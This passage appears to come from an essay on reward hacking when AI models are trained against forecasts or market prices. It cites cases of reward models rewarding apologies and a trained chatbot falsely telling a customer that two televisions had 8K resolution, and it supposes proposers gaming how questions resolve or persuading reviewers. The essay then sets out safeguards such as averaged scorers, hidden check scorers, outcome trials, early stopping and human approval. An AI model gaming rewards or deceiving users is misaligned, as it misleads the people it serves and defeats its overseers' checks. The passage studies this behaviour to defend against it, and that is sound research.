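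The mistakes that models exploit can be trivial. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The most accurate scorer is also not necessarily the safest one to train against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that graders that reason before scoring did better than simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once other models trained against them. Similarly, a good Brier score on ordinary proposals may be poor evidence of accuracy on the unusual proposals that a trained model writes.

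One experiment comes closer to forecasts, because its reward depended on what people expected to happen. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot advised simulated customers choosing between three products. When customers rated the advice before using what they had bought, training on those ratings steadily raised their satisfaction, but the value they got fell below zero, meaning that on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One trained chatbot told a customer who needed an 8K television that two models had that resolution, when none did.

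None of these experiments rewarded a model with a crowd forecast or market price for a proposed action, so applying their results to models that propose actions is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe for AI forecasters, which are learned models with errors of their own. It is less certain for markets, because traders may notice that proposals have started citing dubious pilots, and they lose money if they keep believing them. But they lose money only when someone tries the proposals, since a conditional market refunds everyone otherwise.

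A proposer could also learn to influence how the question resolves, as in the earlier example of padding the bus timetables. A more accurate scorer would more reliably reward such proposals, as well as those that succeed only because a high forecast persuades people to support them.

### Safeguards

Changing the scorer helps if different scorers make different mistakes. Suppose the council averages the forecasts of four models, and the invented pilot raises only one model's forecast. The fakes then get an average forecast of 1.25 points, less than the 2 points for a good proposal. At λ = 4, where fakes had completely displaced good proposals, 99.7% of proposals are now good. Averaging doesn't help if all four models make the same mistake about the pilot, and models with similar training data may well share such errors. *Rubric Dropout* applies a related idea to a single scorer by leaving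 out some of its criteria during training.

The council should also keep one scorer hidden and use it only to check the results, as Kale and colleagues did with their separate test. If the training scorer's forecasts keep rising after the hidden scorer's forecasts stop, the model has probably started to exploit errors in the training scorer. The hidden scorer becomes less useful as a check if developers keep adjusting the training until its forecasts are high too.

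Limiting what the scorer reads can remove the effect of persuasive wording. Liang and colleagues showed customers a simulated result of their purchase before asking for a rating, and training on those ratings raised both the value customers got and their satisfaction. The simulation could be inaccurate, as long as its errors didn't depend on what the chatbot had said. The council could have a clerk reduce every proposal to a plain specification, check its sources and send the scorer only the specification. This would remove the invented pilot, but the model could still learn which kinds of bus route the scorer overrates, because a forecast has to depend on the proposal itself.

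Real outcomes are the best check on errors like that, and a few are enough to reveal a serious problem. Suppose the true effects of the proposals have a standard deviation of 1 point, and a trial measures each with a standard error of 1 point. The average of four randomly chosen trials then has a standard error of about 0.7 points. If the forecasts average 5 points and the trials average close to zero, the council should stop the training and can then retrain the scorer on the trial results. Trials take months, so training needs to pause until the results arrive instead of continuing on thousands of further forecasts.

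Developers can also train less. In the example above, λ = 2 gives the best result in the table, and in *Rubric Dropout* the medical model was best at step 240, before training ended. Finding either stopping point requires a measure other than the reward. A council that lacks such a measure could skip training, have an ordinary model write 100 proposals, and apply the usual precautions against a winner's curse. In the example, this gave nearly 2 points, more than any amount of training did.

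None of these checks would catch the padded timetables, so a person has to read and approve each proposal before anyone acts on it. This approval is also needed during training if the model can send emails or change records. The reviewers' decisions shouldn't become part of the reward, or the model will also learn what persuades reviewers. Reviewers need time and access to the sources, because people can approve a bad proposal, as the customers who bought the wrong television did.
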